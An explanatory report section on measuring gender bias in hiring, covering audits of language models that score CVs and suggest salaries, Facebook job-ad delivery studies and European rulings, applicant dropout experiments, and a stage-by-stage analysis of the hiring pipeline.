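Language models sometimes give different answers to identical inputs, so a few CVs would get a different result even if the auditor changed nothing. The auditor can measure how often this happens by submitting some exact duplicates. Random variation should move results in both directions about equally, so it is unlikely to have caused a 30-to-12 split.

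A tool can pass the paired test and still disadvantage women. A filter that rejects anyone with a two-year employment gap would reject both copies of a CV with such a gap, but it would disadvantage women if they have these gaps more often than men. To find qualified women whom a tool misses for reasons like this, an auditor has to compare real women with real men.

### Recognising people who already do the job

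De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues made this comparison in *Bias in Bios* (2019), before large language models were in common use. They collected 397,340 online biographies in English from 28 occupations and hid the opening sentence of each, which stated the person's occupation. They then trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. Recruiters do something similar when they search websites for people in a particular occupation.

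For each occupation, the researchers calculated the *true positive rate gap*:

gap = share of women in the occupation whom the model recognises − share of men in the occupation whom it recognises

Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest model, which used only the words in a biography and ignored their order, recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. For every 1,000 surgeons, the results would be:

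| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All surgeons | 146 | 854 | 14.6% |
| Recognised as surgeons | 80 | 606 | 11.6% |
| Missed | 66 | 248 | 21.0% |

A recruiter who relied on this model would therefore find a group of surgeons with an even smaller share of women than the profession. The earlier formula for shortlists also works here, with the ratio of the two true positive rates in place of the impact ratio:

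odds(11.6%) = (54.5 / 71) × odds(14.6%)

If a model recognises the minority sex at a lower rate than the majority, that sex will make up a smaller share of the people it recognises than of the occupation. This can happen even when overall accuracy is high, because most people in the occupation belong to the majority sex.

Across the 28 occupations, the gap correlated strongly with women's share, with coefficients between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three types of model. The models tended to miss people of whichever gender was scarcer in an occupation more often.

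Vague biographies help explain the pattern. Suppose two equally common occupations are 15% and 50% women, and a biography fits both equally well. The chance that it belongs to the first occupation is 0.85/(0.85 + 0.50), or 63%, if it contains "he," and 0.15/(0.15 + 0.50), or 23%, if it contains "she." A model that maximizes overall accuracy will therefore assign the man to the first occupation and the woman to the second, so it will misclassify every woman in the first occupation whose biography is equally vague.

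The occupational share is a good benchmark for this task if it is measured among the people the tool searches. Everyone in the comparison already does the job, so with equal true positive rates for women and men, 14.6% of the surgeons the model correctly identifies would be women, the same share as among all surgeons in the data. The national figure of 25.9% for surgeons would be misleading here because the biographies came from the web and don't represent the whole profession.

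De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated what happens when the people a model recognises in one round become the candidates for the next. The imbalances grew over ten rounds. If the ratio for surgeons stayed at 54.5/71, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6%, then 9.2%, then 7.2%. Real occupations change more slowly, because a surgeon whom a search tool misses still has a job. The simulation is more relevant to a hiring process with several automated stages, each receiving only the people who passed the one before.

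### Removing names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a paired test. They removed first names, swapped pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms," and left everything else alone, so no prediction should have changed. The simplest model changed its prediction for 5.5% of biographies, a neural network that read the words in order did so for 4.6%, and a model that averaged numerical representations of the words did so for 12.2%.

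Some of the changes matched familiar stereotypes. Among the female rappers whom the simplest model recognised only after the swap, it had originally classified 14.7% as models. Among the male paralegals whom it recognised only after the swap, it had classified 7.1% as attorneys.

When the researchers deleted the gender signals from the text and retrained the models, the gaps narrowed and overall accuracy stayed about the same. But some gaps remained very large, and the correlation with women's share of the occupation fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

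A separate model could still identify the subject's gender from the edited biographies with up to 68% accuracy, in a sample where guessing would be right half the time. It relied on remaining words such as "women," "husband" and "mother." Too many words correlate with gender for it to be feasible to delete them all.

The remaining gap is hard to interpret because women and men may describe the same work differently or specialise in different parts of an occupation. If female surgeons more often work in fields that resemble general medicine, a model could confuse them with physicians without responding to gender. A recruiter using the model would still miss those women, and would have to decide whether their specialism matters for the vacancy.

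An employer therefore needs both measurements. The paired test shows whether the gender signal changes the result. The true positive rate gap shows whether the tool misses a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, for any reason, but it requires a trustworthy list of who is qualified. *Bias in Bios* had such a list because people had stated their occupations. An employer would have to determine which of 1,000 applicants would do a job well, which is much harder than knowing that someone is a surgeon.

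### Six language models and 98 occupations

Hiring tools increasingly use general-purpose language models, and applicants use the same models to write their CVs. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on November 16, 2026, tested both uses together with six models. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists them as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

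The researchers had the models write 35,280 CVs for 98 US occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation. They randomly assigned the gender stated in the prompt and kept the other conditions the same. Models then scored the candidates and recommended salaries. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, had registered the plan in May 2024. It included a version of the prompt with no stated gender, which can help show whether a gap comes from a penalty for one sex or a bonus for the other.

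The CVs written for women and men differed before they were scored. Those for women more often emphasised friendliness and willingness to help colleagues and take on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. This is higher than the figure in *Bias in Bios*, although the texts and classifiers were too different for a close comparison. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) cautions that the 81% applies to these experimental texts and doesn't show how well an employer could identify a real applicant's gender.

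Averaged over all the occupations, the gap in scores between women and men was close to zero. Within occupations, it depended on who already does the job:

- In occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's.
- In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, women's scores were higher by about the same amount.

Plumbers are in the first group, and registered nurses and childcare workers are in the second. Software developers fall between the two, so neither figure applies directly to Employers A and B.

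The researchers also separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the gender label. Models sometimes scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed, which is the effect a paired test is designed to detect. The wording that models had chosen for women and men also affected scores. A woman applying for a mostly male job could therefore be disadvantaged twice, first when a model wrote her CV and again when a model scored it.

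### From a small score gap to a shortlist

Because a shortlist has a cut-off, even a 2.7% score gap can change who gets on it. In the researchers' simulation of hiring for occupations with less than 10% women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen.

The impact ratio that results from such a gap depends on how selective the screen is. As an illustration, suppose that the 4.8-point gap came from a screen that passes half of all candidates, that equal numbers of women and men apply, and that scores for each sex follow a bell curve with the same spread. The average scores are then 0.12 standard deviations apart. With the same scores and a stricter cut-off, the results would be:

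| Share of candidates who pass | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 18.4% | 21.7% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.85% | 1.17% | 0.73 |

As the screen becomes stricter, the percentage-point gap between women's and men's selection rates shrinks, but the impact ratio gets worse. A model that comfortably passes the four-fifths rule when it removes the weaker half of a pool could fail it when it picks the top 1%.

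Comparing women's share of the shortlist with their share of the occupation would probably not reveal the problem. Suppose a plumbing firm receives applications from 100 women and 900 men, and its tool passes 47.6% of the women and 52.4% of the men. Women then make up 9.2% of those who pass, about three times their 3.1% share of plumbers. An auditor comparing these two shares would think the firm treats women unusually well, even though its tool gives them lower scores because they are women.

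SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School and describes the models as a mirror of the labour market. He recommends auditing each occupation separately because a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. Opposite biases in different occupations can cancel out, which also makes pooled impact ratios unreliable.

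The researchers worked only in English and with US occupations, and they did not follow real vacancies. Real hiring tools also combine a model with an employer's own requirements, which could reduce or increase the gap. The results are good evidence that these six models can respond to gender in a way that follows the occupational base rate, but they don't show how many women have lost interviews as a result.

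In an earlier seminar paper from the project, also called *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (December 2024) reported that leading models discriminated against women, and that the bias grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. The near-zero average in 2026 may reflect newer models, though changes in the experiment could also have contributed.

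### Asking a model to be fair

According to Antipov, adding a prompt instruction to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Telling the models to favour women raised women's scores far too much, regardless of occupation. Carrasco Farré puts the overcorrection at more than 20% and says that, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions.

An overcorrection of 20% is more than seven times the original gap. It would also add to the advantage women already had in nursing and expose the employer to claims from men. A single instruction to favour women cannot correct a bias that favours men in some occupations and women in others.

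Giving the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience did more to reduce stereotypes in the CVs they wrote. This makes sense because a model given more details has fewer to fill in with stereotypes of women or men. But differences in how the models assessed the documents persisted.

Hiding gender from the scoring model is more promising than asking it to ignore gender. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reaches a similar conclusion but still considers it essential to monitor results for each group. Removing the gender label from a CV removes any difference in score caused by the label, but not any caused by the CV's wording. Both *Bias in Bios* and the 81% figure suggest that wording can reveal a lot about gender.

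### Pay recommendations

The models in *Automating inequality?* also recommended lower pay for women. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the average difference was 1.6%, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially large. Carrasco Farré notes that the average is far below the actual gender pay gap. But a woman who treats a model's figure as objective may ask for less, and she has no way of knowing what it would have recommended for a man.

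*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found larger differences in dollar terms. In one experiment, the researchers put 80,000 queries to four models and signalled gender only through names. Every model recommended significantly higher salary targets for men. The difference averaged $5,820 and ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for a Claude model. The models also recommended negotiating ranges that were, on average, $2,961 wider for men.

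These results aren't evidence about shortlisting. Researchers have found that a language model may be more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and rate her as more qualified, yet recommend lower pay for her. An employer that uses one model for both scores and salary offers has to run a paired test on each.

### Why other audits find a preference for women

Several audits have found that language models favour women. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs suited to the profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each model had to choose the better candidate, then choose again with the names swapped. All 22 favoured the women's names.

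Another experiment, with 29 models and 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment, found an advantage for women and for Black candidates. The effects were about as large as that of an extra six months to a year of education. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had ten models score CVs and found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry.

Carrasco Farré thinks the occupational pattern explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It probably explains some of the disagreement, because an average depends on which jobs the researchers chose. If women's scores are 2.7% lower in one type of occupation and 2.7% higher in another, an audit with equal numbers of each will find no gap, while one with three times as many of the first type will find women's scores 1.35% lower. But the pattern can't easily explain why all 22 of Rozado's models preferred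 women, unless the professions he used were mostly female-dominated or the models responded differently to his task.

The measured bias may depend heavily on whether the model scores CVs separately or chooses between them. Suppose a model would score a woman's copy of a CV at 80.1 out of 100 and the man's at 80.0. The scores are almost equal, but if the model has to choose, it could pick the woman every time. This fits Rozado's results, in which women's advantage was negligible when the models rated each CV separately. A forced choice is good at detecting a slight preference but gives little information about its size. On a real shortlist, differences in skills and experience would usually outweigh a tenth of a point, except perhaps when two candidates are nearly tied.

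The order of the candidates can also distort forced choices. Most of the models in Rozado's study tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. If an auditor always listed the woman first, this tendency would look like a preference for women. The auditor should therefore test every pair in both orders, and so should an employer that uses a model to compare real applicants.

However, the format can't be the whole explanation. A 2025 audit using 332,044 Indian job postings also made models choose between an equally qualified woman and man, and they recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in female-associated ones. Unlike in Rozado's test, these models saw a job posting but no detailed CVs, so stereotypes about the job may have had more influence. The models also showed less stereotyping when researchers told them to adopt a less agreeable personality.

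How an auditor signals gender also matters. A line that reads "gender: female" is unambiguous, but real CVs in many countries don't have one. A name is more realistic, though it can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, and a model may not associate an unusual name with either sex. In *Automating inequality?*, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps when only a name signalled gender. GPT 5.4 showed the opposite tendency. An auditor should use the signal found in the CVs the tool will screen, with enough different names that no single one determines the result.

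Training is another likely cause. Developers train a language model to predict text, then use *post-training* to make it follow instructions and suit human preferences. In the experiment with 29 models, demographic effects were small before post-training, which increased the advantage for women by 396%, to about five times its original size. Knowledge at Wharton raises the possibility that developers overcorrected while trying to remove bias. The six models' reaction to an instruction to favour women shows that a crude correction can easily overshoot.

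The occupational pattern seems better supported than any claim about the average. It appears both in scores for detailed CVs and in choices based on job postings, while the average changes with the model, the task and the mix of jobs. An employer cannot learn from these audits how its own tool behaves. The most useful test uses the employer's actual prompt, model version, cut-off and CVs, examines each occupation separately, and is repeated whenever the vendor changes the model.

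Testing gender alone may also miss problems for particular groups of women. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), which summarises an audit of five language models, recommends examining race and gender together. A paired test can do this by giving four copies of each CV names that signal, for example, a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man.

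### Guessing a person's gender and judging a candidate

*Automating inequality?* found that some models penalised women applying for the most male-dominated jobs. Gadhia and colleagues' experiment with a different model, OLMo 3, seems to point the other way, because the model's stories overstated women's share of most occupations, and the overstatement grew with post-training.

The findings are compatible because the tasks differ. When a model writes a story about a software developer and the prompt doesn't specify the character's gender, the model has to choose one. The share of women in the occupation is relevant to that choice. If 1,000 such stories are meant to portray the US workforce accurately, about 203 of the developers should be women.

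Always guessing "man" would be the most accurate way to guess each real developer's gender, and it would be correct 79.7% of the time. Guessing "woman" at random in 20.3% of cases, to match the workforce, would be correct only about 68% of the time. But a model that always chose the likelier gender would write 1,000 stories with no female developers. People who build language models therefore have to decide whether the stories should resemble the workforce, show women and men equally often, or do something in between. This is a decision about portrayal, and reasonable people could choose differently.

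When a woman applies for a job, the employer wants to know how well she would do the work, given her CV, and doesn't need to guess her gender. Women's share of developers doesn't show whether women developers are worse at the job than men with the same experience.

Bayes' rule shows what the base rate can reveal. Women are about 47% of employed people and 20.3% of software developers, so an employed woman is about 0.29 times as likely as an employed man to be a developer:

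(0.203 / 0.797) / (0.47 / 0.53) = 0.29

This is useful for guessing a stranger's occupation. It becomes useless once a CV shows that the applicant has worked as a developer for eight years, because her occupation is then known. Lowering her score because of the 0.29 would count the scarcity of women developers against an applicant who is already one.

Sex could still improve a prediction if women and men with identical CVs differed in average performance. The base rate provides no evidence that they do, or of which group performs better. If employers have made it harder for women to gain experience, a woman with eight years of it might perform better than a man with the same record. Even if an employer had good evidence of such a difference, using it to score individuals would treat them differently because of sex, which Title VII prohibits.

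The boundary is less clear when a tool has little information. A sourcing tool may have only a short profile with no job title, so it has to estimate whether the person is a developer. Using gender could make its estimates more accurate overall, for the same reason as with the vague biographies, but the tool would also miss more of the women who are developers. A recruiter can often avoid this problem by getting more information, such as a fuller profile or a short skills test, before the tool ranks anyone.

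A vaguely worded prompt may also let the occupational share affect a candidate's score. If an employer asks a language model how well a woman "fits" a plumbing job, the model may score her partly on how closely she resembles a typical plumber, who is a man. Asking whether she meets each listed requirement leaves less room for that comparison, but the employer would still need to run a paired test to confirm that the new prompt works.

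Making a model's stories more accurate could make its scoring less fair. If a model writes about too many female software developers, its makers could correct this by strengthening the association between that job and men, but the same training could also lower the scores it gives to women's CVs. The makers would then need to rerun the paired test, where the target is still a difference of zero.

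## Checking whether recruitment has already narrowed the applicant pool

Impact ratios and paired tests cover only the applications a tool receives, so neither can show whether women saw the job advertisement or gave up halfway through the form.

The strongest practical reason to look at an outside figure is to check whether recruitment has already narrowed the applicant pool. Employer B's applicants were 10% women, in an occupation that is 20% women. To explain that gap, the employer would need to look at who saw the advertisement, what it said and who finished applying.

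### How an advertisement finds its audience

Each time someone opens Facebook, its owner, Meta, holds an automatic auction among the advertisements that could appear. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advertisement's score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

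The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Employers usually set a budget and let Meta's software set each bid.

Small differences in predicted click rates can greatly change who sees a job advertisement. Suppose an employer bids $10 per click without mentioning gender, the quality score is zero, and the model predicts that 1.2% of men and 1% of women will click. The advertisement is then worth 12 cents in an auction to reach a man and 10 cents in one to reach a woman. If the value of the best rival advertisement is equally likely to fall anywhere from 8 to 13 cents, the job advertisement wins 80% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. With equal numbers of women and men online, its audience is one-third women.

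Rival advertisers can produce a skew even when the predictions are equal for women and men. If the job advertisement is worth 11 cents for everyone, but rivals' advertisements are worth one cent more when the viewer is a woman, it wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites a real example in which advertisements for jobs in science and technology went disproportionately to men because women were more expensive to reach. It also points out that women and men may actually differ in how often they respond to an advertisement. Accurate predictions then still produce a skewed audience, and equalising it means fewer clicks for the advertiser.

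### Paired advertisements for similar jobs

A platform can defend a skewed audience by arguing that more men than women are qualified for the job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test of that defence. They advertised pairs of real jobs that had similar requirements but were at companies, or in industries, with different shares of women:

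| Job | Mostly male comparison | Comparison with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% at jewellery stores) |

If a platform selects viewers by their qualifications, both advertisements in a pair should reach about the same mix of women and men. The researchers ran both at the same time, with neutral wording and images, and targeted the same list of North Carolina voters, about half of them women, so that both faced the same competition from other advertisers and the same mix of people online. They repeated each comparison with three different lists on both Facebook and LinkedIn. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so they targeted only men in half the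 state's counties and only women in the other half, then inferred viewers' gender from their location.

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforces. For example, women made up a larger share of the audience for Instacart's advertisement than for Domino's. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew, and the ninth was barely significant.

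The LinkedIn result is reassuring but fairly imprecise. In one trial, among viewers whose gender the researchers could infer, women made up 52.7% for Nvidia's advertisement and 53.1% for Netflix's. Each advertisement had about 500 such viewings, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference of less than about six percentage points.

The employer's choice of advertising goal also affected the skew. The researchers first asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the advertisement, a goal known as *conversion*. When they instead asked it to show the advertisement to as many people as possible (*reach*), the skew shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three trials for every job. An employer can reduce this kind of skew by choosing reach, but is unlikely to remove it.

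The design has two weaknesses. It detects a difference between two advertisements, so it would miss a skew that affected both equally, for example if a platform showed every engineering job mostly to men. It also controls for qualifications but not for interest. Perhaps women were more likely to click on a grocery delivery job than a pizza delivery one. But interest is a weaker defence than qualifications, because a woman who never sees an advertisement cannot show interest in it.

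When ads for male-dominated jobs are shown mostly to men, the applicants tend to match the current workforce, so comparing the applicant pool with the occupational share can miss that skew.

### Rulings on Facebook's job advertisements in Europe

Regulators in two European countries have since ruled on simpler tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which placed real job advertisements on Facebook in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across several countries, men were 90.9% of those who saw advertisements for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women were 78.6% of those who saw advertisements for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher.

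On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in prohibited indirect discrimination. The subsidiary acknowledged that its algorithm could use gender as a data point. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. The ruling isn't legally binding, but a court would have to consider it if the case went further.

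France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. In the complainants' tests, the audience was 94% women for a childcare job and 85% men for a pilot's job, according to the watchdog's *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), which doesn't name the platform. The watchdog gave Meta three months to act. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog can't compel a company to comply, but it can publish a special report naming one that ignores its recommendations.

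Unlike the 2021 audit, these tests didn't pair similar jobs, so they can't rule out differences in qualifications. Both regulators still considered the figures strong enough to presume indirect discrimination, which left Meta to rebut that presumption.

An auditor using the occupational share might have passed the French childcare advertisement. Women made up 94% of its audience in the test, and they are 93.2% of childcare workers in the United States (the French share may differ). Women made up 15% of the pilot advertisement's audience, which is probably higher than their share of working pilots. The watchdog objected because men were less likely to learn about the childcare job and women about the pilot's job. It added that women could lose more if the mostly male jobs paid better. The current workforce is a poor benchmark for who should hear about a job, because using it assumes that people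 outside the occupation have no reason to see the advertisement.

### Meta's correction in the United States

Meta had already changed its American system. In 2022, it agreed to build a *Variance Reduction System* to settle a federal discrimination case about housing advertisements, and it voluntarily extended the system to job advertisements. The system compares an advertisement's actual audience with its *eligible audience*, the recently active users who fit the advertiser's targeting. It adjusts bids to bring the two closer.

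For gender, *variance* is the average, across women and men, of the gap between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the actual audience. If the eligible audience is 50% women and the actual audience is 40% women, the variance is ten percentage points. The settlement required a variance of no more than ten points for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views. This limit is looser than the four-fifths rule, because it allows the example above, in which women see the advertisement at only 0.67 times the rate of men.

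In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues ran the same advertisements with and without the system. It reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. The researchers also criticised the settlement for counting views instead of people, because a platform could meet the target by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women.

Their alternative, splitting the budget into separate campaigns for women and men, reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost less. Corpus and Koenecke tried a similar method on Google, where a state agency's advertisements about small-business support had gone disproportionately to users whom Google labelled male. It reduced the skew. However, platforms don't let American employers target job advertisements by gender, so the platform would have to split the budget itself.

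### Who finishes an application when AI assesses it

People may start a job application and then abandon it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two linked field experiments on this, conducted between November 2021 and February 2022.

In the first experiment, researchers advertised a real web developer job and invited job seekers to complete an application. They told a random half that AI software would assess them and the other half that a hiring team would, and kept the rest of the process the same. Women were less likely than men to finish the application when they expected human assessors. Telling job seekers that AI would assess them closed 36% of that gap, partly because more women finished and partly because fewer men did. The number and quality of completed applications did not fall.

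(The paper also describes the change as about 30 percentage points in women's favour. That is hard to reconcile with the 36%, since together they imply an original gap of more than 80 points. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size.)

Surveys of job seekers suggested that expected bias was part of the reason. Some women apparently thought software would treat them more fairly than people would. However, Avery and colleagues cite surveys in which people judged the same hiring decisions to be less fair when AI made them than when humans did, and one in which women were especially likely to consider AI hiring unfair. In another experiment, workers preferred a human decision-maker but chose the algorithm more often when they learned it would ignore gender. Applicants' beliefs about a particular tool may therefore matter more than whether it uses AI.

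The second experiment tested whether women were right to expect bias. Technology sector workers rated the applications, and the researchers randomly varied whether the evaluators saw applicants' names and whether they saw scores from the AI tool. With names visible and no AI scores, the evaluators rated women substantially lower than men. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names, and also when evaluators saw both names and AI scores.

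When the two experiments are combined, adding AI raised women's representation by 30% at the 50th percentile of the ratings and by 160% at the 90th. These are relative increases, so a 160% rise could be from 10% women to 26%. Evaluators' bias and applicants' reluctance both reduced women's chances, so changing both had a larger effect than changing either alone.

The experiments covered one job and one AI tool, the evaluators weren't choosing their own colleagues, and job seekers' opinions of AI may have changed since early 2022. Avery and colleagues calculate that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women to leave fewer women among the top candidates than human assessment did. An employer would still need to test its own tool before telling applicants that software will assess them fairly.

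### Whether similar women and men apply for the same jobs

Some of the difference between women's and men's applications arises before anyone starts an application. In *The Gender Application Gap*, Fluchtmann, Glenny and colleagues (2024) studied the applications of people receiving unemployment insurance in Denmark. Women and men with similar measured characteristics applied for noticeably different kinds of jobs. These differences could account for more than 70% of the pay gap that remained after the researchers adjusted for those characteristics.

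One reason some qualified women don't apply is uncertainty about who counts as qualified. *Whether to Apply* (Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni, 2024) found that in stereotypically male fields, qualified women were less likely than similarly qualified men to apply for more challenging, better-paid work. Making the required qualifications clearer made qualified women more likely to apply.

The wording of an advertisement can matter too. In experiments by Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), women found jobs less appealing when the advertisements used words associated with men, such as "competitive" and "dominant." The wording affected whether women thought they would belong in the job more than whether they thought they could do it. Neutral information can also affect who applies. In an experiment with 2.3 million LinkedIn users, Gee (2019) found that showing how many people had applied for a job made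 users 3.5% more likely to finish an application, with a larger increase for women.

The experiments show that women's willingness to apply depends partly on things the employer controls. Employers accused of unfair recruitment often reply that fewer women wanted the job, which may be true and still be partly a result of how they recruited. If clearer requirements bring in more qualified women, for example, preference alone doesn't explain why those women were missing before.

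A general lack of interest in software development among women also can't explain why only 10% of B's applicants were women, since the occupation's 20% share already reflects that. B would need a more specific explanation, for example that its jobs require night shifts, or that female developers change jobs less often than male developers, which it could check with survey data.

### Comparing four points in recruitment

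An employer can find out where it is losing women by comparing the share of women in four groups: qualified people, people the advertisement reached, people who started an application and people who finished one. The table shows invented figures for B, which in this example advertises only to people whose online profiles list experience as a developer.

| Group | Women | Men | Women's share | What a drop from the previous row suggests |
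|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | – | – | 25% | – |
| Reached by the advertisement | 8,000 | 32,000 | 20% | Skewed delivery, a poor choice of websites or too few women in referral networks |
| Started an application | 250 | 1,750 | 12.5% | Off-putting wording, unclear requirements, or the job's pay, hours or location |
| Finished an application | 100 | 900 | 10% | A long form, unnecessary questions or an expectation of biased assessment |

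The largest loss comes between seeing the advertisement and starting to apply. About 3.1% of the women who saw it started an application, compared with 5.5% of the men. B should therefore look first at the advertisement's content and the job's conditions. It could publish two versions of the advertisement, one with clearer requirements, and compare how many women respond to each. B should also check the application form, because 40% of the women who started it finished, compared with 51% of the men.

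The drop from 25% to 20% suggests a problem with ad delivery. B could ask the platform for a breakdown by gender, optimize the ad for reach instead of conversions, or advertise elsewhere. If B relies on referrals or professional networks, it should check those as well. Fabris and colleagues describe a professional network whose software recommended women as connections less often than men with similar success rates, which could leave women with fewer contacts to tell them about a job.

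Comparing the people reached with the qualified pool makes sense only if the advertisement went to people likely to be qualified. If B had advertised to the general public, an audience of 25% women would have been a bad result, because about half the public are women. The eligible audience would then have been the better comparison.

The data will usually have gaps. At the time of the 2021 audit, LinkedIn gave advertisers no breakdown by gender, and Google lists the gender of some users as "unknown." Many application forms ask about gender on the last page, so the employer never learns the gender of people who gave up earlier. Moving an optional question to the first page, and keeping the answers away from recruiters, would recover much of this missing data.

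B should also record the number of women at each point, because their share can rise without any more women applying. In the web developer experiment, part of the gap closed because men dropped out, and a platform can balance the audience for an advertisement by showing it to fewer men.

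## Judging the claim that the gap is a pipeline problem

Employers that hire few women often blame the pipeline. An employer that knows women's share at each stage can test this claim by calculating where the share falls. The screening tool can be unfair even when the pipeline accounts for most of the gap.

### Dividing the gap between stages

Women are 47% of employed people. Suppose that, for a technical job at one company, they are 22% of qualified people, 18% of applicants, 15% of the shortlist and 14% of hires. The odds formula used earlier for shortlists applies to every step, so multiplying the ratio of women to men at one stage by an odds ratio gives the ratio at the next.

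| Stage | Women's share | Women per 100 men | Odds ratio from the previous stage | Part of the total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people | 47% | 89 | – | – |
| Qualified people | 22% | 28 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Applicants | 18% | 22 | 0.78 | 15% |
| Shortlist | 15% | 18 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Hires | 14% | 16 | 0.92 | 5% |

The four odds ratios multiply to 0.18, which is the whole drop from 89 women per 100 men to 16. The last column uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition so that each step can have a share of the total. For the step from employed to qualified people, that share is log(0.318)/log(0.184), or 68%. (The column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

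The company's pipeline explanation is mostly true, because about two-thirds of the gap arises before anyone is qualified and 82% arises before the company receives any applications.

But the odds ratio for the screening step is also the tool's impact ratio. At 0.80, it only just meets the four-fifths rule, and one fewer woman on a shortlist of 100 would lower it to 0.74. The impact ratio from application to hire is already 0.74 (0.80 × 0.92). If the company had treated male and female applicants alike, about 18 of every 100 hires would have been women instead of 14. A shortage of trained women can't explain the four missing hires, because women who could have filled those places had applied.

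The company could still have a defence that doesn't depend on the pipeline if a smaller share of the women who applied were qualified than of the men, or if the numbers were so small that the shortfall could be due to chance. The shortfall at screening is only 0.8 standard deviations with 1,000 applicants and a shortlist of 100, but 2.6 with 10,000 applicants and a shortlist of 1,000.

Measuring the gap in percentage points makes the company look better than it should. By that measure, screening accounts for only 3 of the 33 points, or 9%, partly because few women remain by that stage. If women were 47% of qualified people and the company recruited and selected exactly as it does now, 34% of its hires would be women. Its own steps would then remove 13 points instead of 8.

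The 22% figure also needs checking, because if "qualified" means having five years' experience, the figure depends on which women other companies hired and kept. Suppose women are 30% of people who complete the training but 22% of those with five years' experience. The odds ratio of 0.32 is then the product of 0.48 for training and 0.66 for early careers, and more than a third of the supposed supply problem arises inside the industry.

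### Field experiments on human employers

Many screening tools are trained on past hiring decisions, so it helps to know how employers treat women and men with equivalent applications. Researchers have tested this in dozens of correspondence experiments.

Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalysed 57 of these experiments. Being a woman raised the chance of a positive reply by 1.2 percentage points on average, but the direction varied, with 37 experiments favouring women and 20 favouring men.

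To explain the difference, Galos and Coppock split the experiments by occupation, which gave 298 separate estimates, and matched each one with women's share of that occupation in the country concerned. The best-fitting line is

effect of being a woman, in points = −3.02 + 8.15 × women's share of the occupation

Women were at a disadvantage in occupations with few women, and men in those with few men. The disadvantage shifted from women to men at 37% women. Language models that score CVs show a similar pattern. Most single experiments were too small to detect it. Only seven of the 37 that covered enough occupations to test for the pattern found a statistically significant one. The later *Errata* corrected several small errors without changing any conclusion.

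For an occupation that is 20% women, the line puts women's disadvantage at 1.4 percentage points. If employers reply to 20% of men, they would reply to 18.6% of women, an impact ratio of 0.93. That passes the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8, but the difference in replies is still disparate treatment because only the applicant's gender differed.

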